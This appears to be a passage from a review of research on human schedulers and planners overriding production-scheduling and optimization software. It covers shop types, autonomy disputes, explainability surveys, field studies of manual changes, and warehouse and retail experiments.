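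Schedulers do not always have more information than their software. For some disruptions, the information was in the software while the scheduler was reading e-mail. E-mail alerts might help, though too many would add to the interruptions.

### How common overriding was

These studies cover few schedulers, so they can't show how widespread overriding was. The best historical evidence is a 1994 survey of smaller British manufacturers by Halsall and colleagues. More than 60% of the companies had staff whose main job was scheduling. Many companies had trouble keeping production stable, for both internal and external reasons, and often had to adjust or override their schedules.

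MacCarthy reports no percentage for the overriding, and "frequently" could mean every hour or every week. Companies may also misjudge how often they do it. At the chemical company, Larco and his co-authors asked schedulers how often they performed tasks such as rescheduling to fit in an order, and found no correlation between their answers and the observers' counts.

The survey also does not show that people were overriding optimizers. Most firms in the 1998 survey that Herrmann cites did not schedule within capacity limits, so many of the schedules that the British companies changed may have been made by hand or by software that ignored capacity. For modern software, Boasson reports one rough estimate from a senior analyst at a large company, who said users departed from its scheduling system's recommendations about 10% of the time.

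In a survey of 30 companies, also published in 1994, Kenworthy and colleagues found that sophisticated software might be neither necessary for good practice nor worth its cost. They put more weight on skilled production control staff and on making scheduling simpler through better management of materials and capacity. Such a survey can't easily separate the effect of good schedulers from everything else that well-run companies do, and software has improved a great deal since. The advice to simplify scheduling is less dated, because it applies whether a person or a program does the scheduling.

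### Whether compensation work should disappear

Much of this work exists because something else has gone wrong. If purchasing had ordered the handles, nobody would need a courier. One can therefore object that the skill researchers admire in schedulers compensates for bad data or bad organization, and that the company should fix those problems instead.

At the chemical company, two of the schedulers had to tell sales representatives the status of certain orders themselves because SAP updated late. Faster updates would have kept the representatives better informed and left the schedulers more time for monitoring and decisions. Passing on information took about two hours a shift, roughly half of the time spent on informational tasks. If better order data saved each scheduler only 30 minutes of that, the department's 36 schedulers would together gain 18 hours a day.

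Compensation can also hide the problem that makes it necessary. When a scheduler always finds the missing handles in time, the plant manager never sees a late order and has no reason to change how purchasing works. MacCarthy accepts much of this objection. He says companies may cause some of their own troubles, including unrealistic plans, poor capacity decisions and badly maintained machines. He also says that a company that has identified its compensation work can reduce it by improving its processes, information systems and habits with data.

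He replies that a company should not take its reliance on people as a sign that its system performs poorly. Some processes, such as steel rolling, are inherently unreliable, and some industries, such as clothing, may have suppliers who cannot adapt quickly. Companies also merge, change their products and buy new machines, so a procedure that worked last year may not fit this year. In such a company, fixing today's faults will not prevent new ones, and somebody has to deal with each new fault until the company fixes it.

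McKay's thesis gives some support to this reply. At one factory he recorded about 250 non-routine decisions. Ordinary events, such as a machine failure or a batch of wrong parts, triggered most of them, but the scheduler's final sequence was different in almost every case, so a standard procedure for each kind of event probably wouldn't have been enough. The variety alone doesn't prove that the plant needed a person, though, since an optimizer would also produce a different sequence for each breakdown. The case for a person is stronger when the solution depends on a fact or a favor that the program can't obtain.

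A company could sort its compensation work by recording why each task arose. If schedulers chase the same late update every day, the company should fix the update. If the problems keep changing, such as a flooded storeroom one week and a supplier strike the next, it needs someone who can improvise. Before automating a task, the company should also check what else the scheduler gets out of it. For example, a sales representative who calls about an order may mention that the customer can wait until Friday, and the scheduler would lose that information if a status screen made the call unnecessary.

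## Wiers's company studies and the freedom of the shop floor

In his doctoral thesis at Eindhoven, *Human-computer interaction in production scheduling* (1997), Vincent Wiers studied who should deal with the exceptions a company can't prevent. The thesis contains five field studies. According to the *Handbook of Production Scheduling*, their common result was that a computer system could have taken over the routine tasks, but a human scheduler had to handle the exceptional situations.

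The claim that software "could have taken over" routine tasks is a researcher's judgment about work that people were still doing. In *A framework decision support in production scheduling tasks*, Wiers and van der Schaaf (1997) wrote that industrial scheduling was still mainly manual despite immense research efforts. They used four cases to illustrate how the best division of work between scheduler and software depends on the type of production. A stronger test of that judgment would have given the routine tasks to a program and measured the effect on deliveries.

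Another of Wiers's cases is a large bulk terminal, which moves and stores loose cargo. Although a terminal manufactures nothing, Wiers (1997), in *Decision support systems for production scheduling tasks*, found that its operations largely resembled those of semi-process industries, which handle material partly in bulk and partly as separate items. In his five-step design method, the designer analyzes production, analyzes the scheduler's tasks, redesigns those tasks, designs the software and finally introduces it. The designer therefore decides how to divide the work before choosing any software functions.

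If a coal ship of the usual size arrives on time at such a terminal, assigning its usual berth is routine, and a program could do it. If the ship arrives two days late and another cargo has taken its storage space, somebody has to find a customer who will collect cargo early. A designer who began with the software might build an excellent program for assigning berths and never learn that the hard part of the scheduler's job is arranging storage by telephone.

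### How an exception becomes routine

McKay and Wiers explain the boundary between routine and exception with a three-level model by the psychologist James Reason. At the skill-based level, people act almost automatically and only check now and then that all is well. If the result differs from what they expected, they move to the rule-based level, where they look for an if-then rule that fits the situation. If no rule fits, they move to the knowledge-based level, where they work out what is wrong, think of several solutions and choose one.

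In a hypothetical print shop, the scheduler puts each new job into the next free slot without much thought. When press 3 breaks down, she follows a rule to use press 5 and allow 20% more time. When the only supplier of a special ink goes bankrupt, she has no rule and must work out a solution. But if she finds a good substitute, she will remember it and use it as a rule the next time that ink runs short.

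McKay and Wiers match each of these levels to the kind of data it involves. Skill-based work needs only the well-defined data in a company's systems, and rule-based work needs somewhat more. Knowledge-based work involves information that is incomplete, ambiguous, wrong or missing. A company can therefore move work from the scheduler to the software by recording what the scheduler has learned, as long as the same kind of problem recurs.

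They also expect software to produce better schedules than a person, as well as save time, only when the rules are clear and there are so many possible schedules that the best one is not obvious. Their examples are a process plant with many combinations, and a group of automated cells where products can take many routes but the process is stable and well known. If a shop has only three jobs a day and always runs them in the same order, a program can do little more than save the scheduler some typing.

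### Four types of shop

Some exceptions never reach the scheduler because people at the machines deal with them. An operator who notices a worn tool might run another job while a colleague replaces it. Wiers calls this ability to handle exceptions on the shop floor human recovery. Shop-floor autonomy is the freedom of operators and supervisors to depart from the schedule. In his thesis, Wiers classified shops by whether they have human recovery and by how uncertain their production is, to decide how much autonomy each should have.

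| | Little uncertainty | Much uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| People on the floor cannot recover from disturbances | Smooth shop | Stress shop |
| People on the floor can recover from disturbances | Social shop | Sociotechnical shop |

In a smooth shop, little goes wrong. An invented example is an automated bottling line that fills five kinds of drink. A program can set the order of the drinks and their exact start times, and the line follows them. The scheduler then mainly decides policy, such as how many days of stock to hold or how much lateness to accept in return for less cleaning.

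A social shop is also fairly predictable, but its operators can react to small disturbances faster than a scheduler can. McKay and Wiers would give them a recommended order and time for each job, with limits on how far they may move it. Suppose a printer has a two-hour label job planned for 9:00. The paper arrives at 8:00 and a truck collects the labels at 14:00, so the job can start at any time from 8:00 to 12:00. If the press will change to blue ink at 10:00 anyway, the operator can run the blue labels then and avoid an extra wash. The scheduler doesn't have to approve this, because the labels will still be ready for the truck. Separate limits for each job are not quite enough, because if two such jobs both have to start by 12:00 and the operator postpones both until then, one will be late.

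In a stress shop, the plan often fails and operators can do little about it. On a hypothetical painting line, the robots stop several times a day. The operators can't paint by hand and don't know whether the factory's other line has room. A program with data on both lines could follow a fixed rule, such as moving all jobs due today to the other line whenever a stop lasts more than 20 minutes. McKay and Wiers consider this type of shop well suited to software because they assume that the information is reliable and that programmers can write the responses in advance. In *A conceptual framework of the applicability of production scheduling*, however, Romero-Silva, Santos and Hurtado-Hernández (2022) associate the stress shop with high uncertainty and high complexity, and expect its performance to suffer because people can't recover from disruptions. If the database has the wrong capacity for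 the other line, the 20-minute rule will only move the delay there.

In a sociotechnical shop, information and execution are uncertain, but people can improvise. In a hypothetical workshop that repairs ship engines, nobody knows what an engine needs until the mechanics open it, but they can then swap tasks or borrow a part from another engine. For problems like these, McKay and Wiers suggest that the program build only a simple starting plan, for instance by taking jobs in order of priority and giving each the earliest free capacity, and that developers focus on helping the scheduler understand the situation and change the plan. The scheduler could set the week's priorities and let the mechanics decide the daily order. In 2006, McKay and Wiers knew of no commercial system that properly supported this kind of shop by recognizing patterns, predicting problems and recommending solutions.

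They rank the smooth shop as the best place for a scheduling system, followed by the stress shop, the social shop and the sociotechnical shop. The stress shop ranks above the calmer social shop because a programmer can specify the responses in it, while people in the social shop will alter the details of any schedule. If they accept a plan that is close enough, though, software can do most of the scheduling there too.

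The typology treats both characteristics as given, but a company can change them. If the painting company gave its operators a screen showing the other line's workload and let them move jobs, it would create human recovery. A large factory may also contain several types, such as a smooth packing line next to a sociotechnical repair bay. The four types are therefore more useful for deciding what to do in one part of a plant today than for classifying whole companies.

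### Disagreement over who may change the plan

Wiers later studied autonomy in companies with APS systems. Introducing such a system often moves planning and scheduling decisions from the shop floor to the system, and the scheduler and people on the shop floor may then disagree about how much freedom remains. In *The relationship between shop floor autonomy and APS implementation success*, Wiers (2009) compared two cases at opposite extremes in both the level of autonomy and its effect on the system's success. He concluded that different divisions of autonomy can work in the same situation, but that disagreement about the division is a key reason an APS project may fail.

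An invented example shows how this can happen. The supervisors in a plastics factory have always run light colors before dark ones. A new APS system gives every job a starting time, which the scheduler expects the supervisors to follow, but they treat the times as suggestions and keep to their usual order. By noon, the system shows a red job on machine 4, which is running a white one. When a rush order arrives, the system calculates a new schedule as if machine 4 were running the red job. The supervisors conclude that the system's schedules are useless, and the scheduler concludes that the supervisors are sabotaging the system.

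The factory could solve this by making the times binding, provided the program includes the rule about colors. It could also schedule only by shift and let the supervisors choose the order within each shift. Under either arrangement, the program would have accurate information about what it controls. If the factory kept exact times but let people ignore them, that information would be inaccurate unless they reported every change.

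Two cases can show that such a problem exists but not how common it is. The cause could also run the other way, because supervisors will probably demand more freedom if the schedules are poor. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to ask people about autonomy before the system goes live and then follow its use. Wiers has seen the problem firsthand, though from the supplier's side, in a number of APS projects at the software company Quintiq. Wiers and de Kok say that these projects are complex and costly and carry a significant risk of failure. Their textbook includes agreement on who decides what among the issues to consider before a company applies an APS system.

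The type of shop still seems to matter. In *Shop floor characteristics influencing the use of advanced planning and scheduling systems*, Kjellsdotter Ivert (2012) compared three companies that used an APS scheduling module on different shop floors. According to Romero-Silva and colleagues, both this study and Wiers's found that APS systems suited smooth shops better than sociotechnical ones, where constant change made it hard for the software to produce feasible schedules.

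A scheduling system can fail even in a smooth shop, because its success also depends on the quality of the data and how people use the system. In *Use of Advanced Planning and Scheduling (APS) systems* (2012), a thesis based on four case studies and a survey, Kjellsdotter Ivert found that APS systems could save planning time and produce schedules that people could follow, but could also make planning harder and produce schedules that were incorrect or difficult to retrace. According to Kjellsdotter Ivert, how a company should use its system depends on the complexity of its planning environment, while how it actually uses the system depends on how it introduced the system and organized its planning.

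### When the order of jobs matters

Even a company with a suitable shop and an agreed division of work may gain little from a better sequence. Portougal and Robb argued this in *Production Scheduling Theory* (2000) for plants with short production times or negotiable capacity. They recommended caution with complex models and said that companies often benefit more from suitable performance measures and planning periods, better negotiation over capacity, and less uncertainty.

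Romero-Silva and colleagues propose a more specific condition: matching the scheduling approach to the type of factory matters only when the factory uses its resources heavily. They classify factories by how quickly conditions change and how complex the scheduling problem is, and match each type with an approach. The condition is a hypothesis, which their three company cases illustrate but don't test.

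A standard queueing model shows why heavy use might make the difference. Jobs arrive at random at one machine, their processing times vary widely, and the machine takes jobs in order of arrival. If the machine is busy for a share u of the time, an average of u / (1 − u) jobs are waiting when it finishes one. The scheduler has a choice only if at least two jobs are waiting, which happens with probability u².

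| Share of time the machine is busy | Average number of jobs waiting when it comes free | Chance that at least two are waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 25% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 49% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 81% |

At 50% utilization, even a skilled scheduler usually has nothing to decide at this machine, but at 90% there is usually a queue, and a poor choice can delay many jobs.

But the sequence can also affect how busy the machine is. Suppose a machine is available for 80 hours a week and has 70 hours of processing to do. If the scheduler groups similar jobs, set-ups take 4 hours and the machine is busy 92.5% of the time. With a careless sequence that needs 10 hours of set-ups, the machine is busy all week and there is no spare time if it breaks down. A manager who looked only at the 70 hours might underestimate how much the sequence matters.

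Researchers disagree about which factories benefit most. Portougal and Robb thought that scheduling theory might apply better to job shops than to flow shops that produce in batches, where short production times are more common. Romero-Silva and colleagues contrast this with a 2011 study by Tenhiälä, who argued that a rough check of capacity may suit job shops best, and that detailed scheduling fits production lines and batch processes with a controlled bottleneck. These views may both be partly right, because a job shop can have long queues, which make the order of jobs important, and such frequent changes that a detailed schedule is soon out of date. Such a shop needs good sequencing decisions, but a person may have to make them during the day.

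### Why frequent rescheduling calls for transparency

Transparency is how well a user can see why the software produced a schedule. Wiers argued in his thesis that schedulers need more of it when they have to reschedule often. In an uncertain shop they want direct control, and a program that changes the plan for reasons they can't see hinders them.

Part of the reason is time. Suppose a scheduler needs ten minutes to work out why a new schedule differs from the old one. This hardly matters in a smooth shop with one schedule a day, but it takes two hours a day in a shop that reschedules twelve times. If the program lists the jobs it has moved and gives a reason for each, the scheduler might need one minute each time, or twelve minutes a day.

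A reason also helps the scheduler find mistakes in the data. If the program shows that it postponed a job because the material will arrive at 14:00, a scheduler who has just seen the material in the yard can correct the entry. The scheduler can do this without understanding the search algorithm, as long as the program shows which facts forced the change.

The *Handbook* connects the need for control to a distinction by Donald Norman, a researcher on the design of everyday objects. When a problem is critical, new or poorly specified, people want to work on it directly, without noticing the technique they are using. When the work is laborious or repetitive, they prefer to give a command and let the computer do it. McKay and Wiers therefore want a display that leaves out the details of areas that are running smoothly and gives the scheduler full control over areas in trouble. They call this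 a major challenge because the program would have to distinguish between the two kinds of area.

Feedback on results, as well as explanation, can get people to use a program's advice. In an experiment described in the *Handbook*, Davis and Kotteman (1995) gave people a production planning task and a decision rule. The participants used the rule more when they could compare their own results with what it would have achieved. Telling them how the rule affected performance was somewhat less effective. Such a comparison is difficult in a factory because conditions keep changing and people may not agree on what counts as a good result.

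### What eleven planners wanted to know

Recent research gives some idea of what transparency should include. In *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) gave a 31-question questionnaire to the full team of eleven production planners for the German sites of a large multinational manufacturer, with researchers present to explain anything unclear.

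The company already used a simple search algorithm to order the jobs for its frozen zone, the coming three to ten days in which it tried to keep the plan stable. Planners had to adjust the algorithm's solutions by hand every day, and to repair plans the same way when a delivery failed to arrive. The researchers had developed a program for these repairs that could find the best solution under its assumptions in an acceptable time. But the company's databases were incomplete, so the assumptions were sometimes wrong. Planners had said in earlier conversations that they would recheck or ignore any plan proposed without an explanation.

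In the questionnaire, six of the eleven planners said they would not trust a repaired plan without additional information, and eight said the same about the daily ordering of jobs. If rescheduling creates a special need for transparency, one might have expected more of them to distrust the repaired plan. The survey is only weak evidence against Wiers's argument, because the difference is two people and a daily plan may contain more decisions to check than a repair. It does suggest that planners want reasons for an ordinary plan as well.

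None of the eleven planners gave an unqualified yes when asked whether they would trust the program to repair plans well if it had done so in the past. One said no, three wanted a description of each solution, and seven wanted both a description and an explanation of how the program had found it. The questionnaire recorded what planners expected to do, whereas the experiment by Davis and Kotteman, which might seem to contradict it, measured what people did. After a year of good plans, some of the planners might stop reading the explanations.

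The planners' other answers were quite practical:

| Subject | Answer | Planners out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Tables | 8 |
| Form | Bullet points | 5 |
| Form | Graphs | 2 |
| Number of plans to show | The three best | 7 |
| Content | Why a plan that may break a constraint is still worth choosing | 8 |
| Length of information about the search | No more than a small pop-up note | 9 |

Eight also asked for a detailed description of the algorithms, although the researchers had expected planners not to want the technical details. Such a description seems hard to fit into a pop-up note. The planners may have wanted one thorough introduction and short notes afterward. Heider and colleagues acknowledge that they can't generalize from eleven people at one company, and that only tests of working software can show which explanations help.

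### A test with 28 employees

Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) did test working software in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, though for field service instead of a factory. Their participants were 28 employees of Terranova, an Italian company that makes software for utilities. Each had to improve schedules that assigned jobs at different places to traveling workers. The schedules were inefficient or broke a rule, for example by giving a job to someone without the necessary skill.

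Participants did half of the questions by hand and half with a tool. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups so that each set of questions appeared in both conditions. The tool represents each assignment of a job to a worker as an argument and checks which arguments conflict. If moving a job to another worker would shorten the longest workload, the tool marks the current assignment as inefficient and suggests the move. It also draws charts of travel distance and working time.

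| | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54% | 74% |
| Median time per question | 368 seconds | 71 seconds |

These differences are large, but they reflect the effect of the whole tool. A participant could have accepted a suggested move without reading the reason, so the test can't show how much the explanations contributed. To find out, Leigh and colleagues would need another group that received the same suggestions and charts without reasons. The saving of almost five minutes per question may matter to a scheduler who has to revise plans all day, whatever its source.

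The scoring also favored the tool, because a schedule counted as correct if it passed the tool's own checks. In one sample question, worker 1 visits site B and worker 2 visits sites C, D and A. The researchers give moving C to worker 1 as a correct solution. By the paper's coordinates, this shortens the longest round trip from 22.2 to 19.5 units, but moving A instead would shorten it to 16.6. If distance was the only criterion, the approved answer was not the best. Leigh and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's algorithm was imperfect and that participants sometimes found better solutions by hand. On one question about working time, the tool recommended an inferior schedule, and every respondent gave an answer that was optimal by the tool's standards.

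The participants did worst on a question in which one job required two instruments that different workers were carrying. Only 29% gave a correct schedule. The tool kept suggesting that they move the job, which could not help because neither worker had both instruments. The participants first had to move one of the instruments.

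## Whether manual changes improve results

The Terranova employees were answering test questions, so a program could score every schedule they submitted. In a factory, breakdowns and late deliveries also affect the result, and nobody finds out how well the rejected schedule would have worked that day. Vincent Wiers nevertheless tried to measure how schedulers' decisions affect performance in *A Quantitative Field Study of the Decision Behavior of Four Shop Floor Schedulers* (1996).

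### Four schedulers at a truck manufacturer

The four schedulers worked for a truck manufacturer. According to McKay and Wiers, the study's model used performance variables for the results, action variables for what the schedulers did, and disturbance variables for what went wrong. In a hypothetical axle department, these could be the number of late orders each day, the number of jobs the scheduler moved, and the hours machines were down. With enough days of records, a researcher can check whether, among days with similar breakdowns, those with more moved jobs had fewer late orders.

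Schedulers who controlled equivalent production units made decisions quite differently. MacCarthy adds that some showed "nervous" decision behavior, which probably means that they changed the schedule often. Findings from a study of one scheduler may therefore not apply to others. In 1971, for example, Dutton and Starbuck captured in two equations how a scheduler at a textile company estimated the running time of two machines. Such equations may fit one scheduler well but not a colleague. Whether manual changes help or hurt may also depend on the scheduler, even within the same plant.

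Wiers also found that a good schedule did not guarantee good performance. A schedule with no late jobs on paper can still lead to late orders if a machine fails or a supervisor runs the jobs in a different sequence, and a mediocre schedule can do well in a quiet week. The improvement a manual change makes to the schedule on paper is therefore only part of its effect.

Some actions that helped in the short term did harm later. Suppose the axle scheduler splits a batch on Monday to get 20 urgent axles out that day. The rest of the batch then needs a second two-hour set-up, which makes two other orders late on Thursday. A researcher who compares each day's actions with the same day's results will count Monday as a success and find nothing in Thursday's actions to explain the late orders.

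McKay and Wiers give no effect sizes for these findings, and neither they nor MacCarthy mentions an optimizer at the truck manufacturer. The study concerns schedulers' actions in general, so it can't show whether overriding a computer's decisions helped.

### More changes on bad days

Schedulers tend to intervene when something has gone wrong, which makes their changes look worse than they are. The table illustrates this with 100 hypothetical days in the axle department.

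| | Days with manual changes | Late orders per day | Days without manual changes | Late orders per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breakdown | 5 | 1 | 55 | 2 |
| Breakdown | 35 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| All days | 40 | 6.3 | 60 | 2.7 |

Manual changes reduce the number of late orders by one a day when the machines are running and by three a day when one has broken down. The bottom row shows more than twice as many late orders with manual changes, but this is misleading because 35 of the 40 days with changes were days with a breakdown.

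Recording the breakdowns solves the problem here, which is why a model like Wiers's needs disturbance variables. But breakdowns also differ in ways the records may not show. If the scheduler makes changes mainly when the technician says a repair will take all day, the days with changes will still be the worse ones within the second row. Conversely, a scheduler will seem more effective than she is if she steps in only when there is an easy solution and leaves the schedule alone on hopeless days.

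Successful precautions are even harder to detect, because the records show a manual change followed by an ordinary day whether or not the precaution was needed.

According to McKay and Wiers, the 1996 study's discussion of methods showed that a reliable quantitative model of production scheduling is very difficult to build. More data would not remove this difficulty, because a longer record would have the same gaps.

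### Human schedules on a conveyor belt

Another approach is to calculate how long a factory's completed jobs would have taken with a different schedule. Bock and Bruhn (2019), in *Case study on scheduling cyclic conveyor belts*, did this for a manufacturer in southern Germany with more than 500 employees.

The company makes one main product in many variants. Molds travel around a circular conveyor belt with about 20 slots, past industrial robots and a hydraulic press. Each variant needs its own molds, and the company normally has between one and eight per variant. A mold stays on the belt until the line has made all the required units of its variant. The line finishes one job before it starts the next, so it wastes capacity if only a few molds are still going around at the end of a job.

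A small invented example shows why the order matters. A belt has two slots, and there is one mold for each of three variants. The job calls for six units of A, three of B and three of C. If the workers start with A and B, they can replace B with C after three rounds and finish the job after six. If they start with B and C, they can't start A until after the third round, and A then takes six more rounds with the other slot empty, for a total of nine.

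At the German company, the workers who serviced the line chose the order from experience and, as far as Bock and Bruhn could see, mostly by intuition. The study mentions no computer-made schedule that the workers could have changed. It therefore compares human schedules with an algorithm's, but does not measure the effect of manually changing a computer-made schedule.

The company supplied data on 349 jobs over roughly six months. Bock and Bruhn tried four simple algorithms, each with one second of computing time per job. The simplest repeatedly put the molds in random order and kept the best result. The second favored variants with many units to make per mold, such as A in the example. The other two added a search that swapped pairs of molds. The table compares the total running times of the algorithms' schedules with those of the workers' schedules and with a lower bound, which no schedule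 can beat.

| Schedule | Workers = 100% | Lower bound = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100.0% | 108.8% |
| Random | 93.5% | 101.7% |
| Random with swaps | 93.1% | 101.2% |
| Weighted random | 92.8% | 101.0% |
| Weighted random with swaps | 92.6% | 100.8% |

The best algorithm saved 7.4% of the running time. A perfect one could have saved at most 8.1%, which Bock and Bruhn estimate at roughly 60 hours of production a month. They call the workers' performance "actually quite good", and in a large number of jobs no algorithm improved on it.

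One such job called for 239 units and had only 18 molds, which all fit on the belt at once. Any schedule that used them all was practically optimal, but the belt still ran below capacity. To improve jobs like this, the company would have to change how it groups orders into jobs at the planning stage. On a job with 1,311 units and 27 molds, the belt emptied sharply toward the end of the workers' schedule, while the algorithms kept it fuller for much longer.

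These savings were only calculated in a model. To check the model, Bock and Bruhn used it to calculate how long each job should have taken in the workers' order, then compared this with the actual time, excluding pauses of ten minutes or more. The two times were correlated, though not perfectly. The model leaves out the occasional removal of molds for cleaning. It also assumes that the belt moves at a constant speed, whereas the real belt moved somewhat faster with fewer molds on it. This assumption probably overstates the algorithms' savings, because they save time by keeping the belt full.

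The algorithms also used data corrected after the jobs had run. In some jobs the workers had used more molds than the company's records listed, and Bock and Bruhn raised the number in the data to match, but an algorithm run before the job would have had to rely on the records. In the few jobs where the workers did far worse than the algorithms, Bock and Bruhn suspect external events that the model does not cover, rather than bad planning. They still expect that the company could achieve a good part of the savings in practice. A trial on the line would show how much, especially if the workers could change the algorithm's order and somebody recorded each change and the reason for it.

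The result of any such comparison depends on the measure as well as the model. In *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025), ten experts judged schedules from a new program over 16 sessions. They were satisfied overall, but several noted that the schedules packed the work tightly and finished some of it early, which can add storage costs. The program's measure penalized only lateness, so making one product up to a full day later would not have changed the score, even though a scheduler who made that change by hand might have saved the company money.

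### A manufacturer that planned in spreadsheets

The conveyor workers' choices lost some running time, but they always produced a schedule the line could carry out. DeJans (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, describes a company where manual adjustments hid contradictions among the planners' requirements. Adam DeJans Jr., now a senior research scientist at Amazon, worked inside the company on its new planning system. He does not name the company, but describes it as one of the world's largest manufacturers, with plants on several continents.

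The people in this account were planners and did not sequence jobs on machines. Dozens of them kept their own spreadsheets, which a coordinator reconciled by hand over several weeks. They had no optimizer at first. When two requirements conflicted, somebody would quietly lower a forecast or pressure a supplier.

DeJans's group then entered the requirements into one model. In one meeting, a planner wanted at least 600 units of a popular product, a second said that no product could take up more than 40% of the plant's output, and a third gave the plant's capacity as 1,000 units. The last two requirements together limit any product to 400 units. The optimizer found no plan that satisfied all three requirements and identified them as the source of the conflict. One planner eventually said that the 600 might be flexible if some customer commitments could move to the following month.

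The group introduced further functions in stages. One allowed the optimizer to break a requirement at a price:

score = profit − penalty × amount of the violation

Suppose 600 units are required but the 40% limit allows only 400, and the penalty is $50 for each unit short and $30 for each unit over the limit. Making 400 units incurs $10,000 in penalties and making 600 incurs $6,000, so the optimizer will exceed the limit if profit is otherwise the same. Users choose the penalties, so these figures partly reflect their own priorities. Users can also see from the calculation how much profit a requirement costs. One procurement manager learned that a minimum purchase agreed three years earlier was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars per planning cycle, and removed it the same afternoon.

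The planners also had good objections to the optimizer's plans. The first optimal plan included a difficult changeover and depended on an unreliable supplier to increase its deliveries smoothly. The group therefore had the program produce several plans with nearly the same profit. In one case, the third-best plan cost 0.3% of the margin and avoided a troublesome changeover. The original model also let production swing widely from month to month. Planners had always smoothed out these swings by hand, so the group added stability to the model as a second goal after profit.

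DeJans reports that over two years the system made possible more than 40,000 additional finished units a year and a profit improvement of nearly $400 million. Planning cycles shrank from weeks to hours. He calls the figures aggregate and approximate. He doesn't give the company's total output, so it's unclear whether 40,000 units is a large increase, and he doesn't compare the company with a similar one that kept its spreadsheets. Other changes over the two years may have contributed, and DeJans was assessing a project he had worked on.

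The figures also compare the whole new process with the old one, so they can't show whether planners gained or lost by departing from the optimal plan. The planner who gives up 0.3% of the margin expects the easier changeover to make up for it. To find out whether it does, the company would have to record such choices and compare the trouble planners expected with what happened, including at plants that went ahead with the difficult changeover.

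### Overconfidence, poor feedback and fear

Besides private knowledge, people sometimes change plans because of past experience that no longer applies. DeJans watched a supply planner spend 45 minutes making a plan meet a supplier's minimum order, although the agreement had expired two quarters earlier. The planner had once had a bad experience with such a minimum and wanted to avoid another. If an observer had asked about the change, the planner's reason would have sounded sensible but been out of date.

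Overconfidence may explain some manual changes. Kleinmuntz (1990), as summarized by McKay and Wiers, suggested that people still use their heads instead of formulas because they are unwilling to settle for a technique they know to be imperfect and believe, perhaps wrongly, that more mental effort gives better results. This was particularly true of people who were confident in their expertise. An experienced scheduler could therefore reject a program that is wrong one time in ten, even if the scheduler is wrong two times in ten.

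Schedulers often have little chance to discover such errors. Den Boer used a model much like Wiers's to study planners who worked with material requirements planning, and concluded that they lacked feedback when they set safety times and safety stocks. For example, a planner might order a part two days earlier than necessary as a precaution. An angry supervisor will call if the part still arrives too late, but nobody complains if it arrives too early and sits on a shelf. After a few calls the planner may raise the margin to five days, and will probably never learn that three would have been enough.

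More feedback does not always help. McKay and Wiers cite research by Johnson and colleagues (1993) suggesting that knowing only the results of a complex task may be counterproductive, because people can't see how their actions led to them. People may worry about their competence instead of learning to do the task better. In a laboratory scheduling experiment, Levy and colleagues (1995) found that people's willingness to seek feedback depended on how private they expected it to be. A company might therefore do better to show each scheduler privately what happened to the orders he or she moved than to post a weekly ranking.

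Fear of replacement is harder to identify. A scheduler who expects to lose the job to a program has a reason to make enough changes to seem indispensable, and will probably give an operational reason for each one. DeJans found that planners resisted less once they could choose among several plans. He believes they had wanted to keep control because they were accountable for the results. But planners who feared for their jobs would also have welcomed a system that required them to choose, so his finding is consistent with either motive.

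Asking when manual changes work may be more useful than asking people why they make them. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* used data from a large retailer where managers could override forecasts. Selective overrides improved the forecasts when there was little historical data or much uncertainty. Discretion could do harm when managers were under pressure from others in the company or had the wrong incentives. If the same holds in factories, a scheduler's change deserves more trust when the product is new than when the plant has made it many times, and less trust when the sales director is pressing for the change.

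### Experiments outside the factory

Experiments can avoid the problem of bad days by assigning treatments to cases at random. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a large experiment in the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, described in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*. An algorithm generated instructions for which items to put in which box and in what order. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

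Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure from the algorithm's instructions. In the first, the packer has more information than the algorithm and finds a better solution. In the second, the packer is unwilling or unable to follow the instructions exactly, for example because the items fit into the prescribed box only in one awkward arrangement. The distinction also matters in factories, where a supervisor may ignore a sequence because a crane is out of order or because the sequence requires six tool changes in one morning.

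The researchers then wrote an algorithm that predicted when a packer would switch to a larger box and adjusted its instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new or the old algorithm. For the packages the new algorithm targeted, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

This experiment varied the instructions and shows that an algorithm can improve by allowing for what people will do. Because packers in both groups could ignore the instructions, it doesn't show what would have happened if Alibaba had required packers to follow them. That requirement might have made results worse for packages that didn't fit as calculated.

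*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a 2022 talk, describes a field experiment with a system that recommended orders to store managers. It reports that managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none. The abstract attributes this behavior to biases. Some managers may also have known something about their stores that the system did not, such as a full storeroom. Knowing only whether managers delayed or hurried an order isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

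Packers, like dispatchers, carry out an algorithm's decisions on the spot and sometimes have good reason not to. But a large warehouse packs thousands of boxes, each quickly, and a poor choice for one box hardly affects the next. On a busy machine, moving one job changes when all the later ones start. If a researcher randomly chose which jobs a scheduler could move, the moved jobs would also affect those left in place, which would bias the comparison between the two groups.

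Using schedulers' past departures from the software's schedule to improve the algorithm should carry over better. If a scheduler always leaves an hour free after a certain die change, a program could predict this and leave the hour free itself. A programmer should first find out why the scheduler does this, because a program that learned only the habit would keep the hour free whether or not it was still needed. The die may need the hour to warm up, or the habit may date from a machine that the plant scrapped years ago.

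A related proposal is to save people from reviewing recommendations they would accept anyway. Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025), in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, point out that planners may rarely adjust the recommendations of a well-tuned decision support system, and that their adjustments may even make the results worse. Predicting which recommendations a planner will adjust could let a company automate the others, but the planner's adjustments to the remaining recommendations would not necessarily improve the results.

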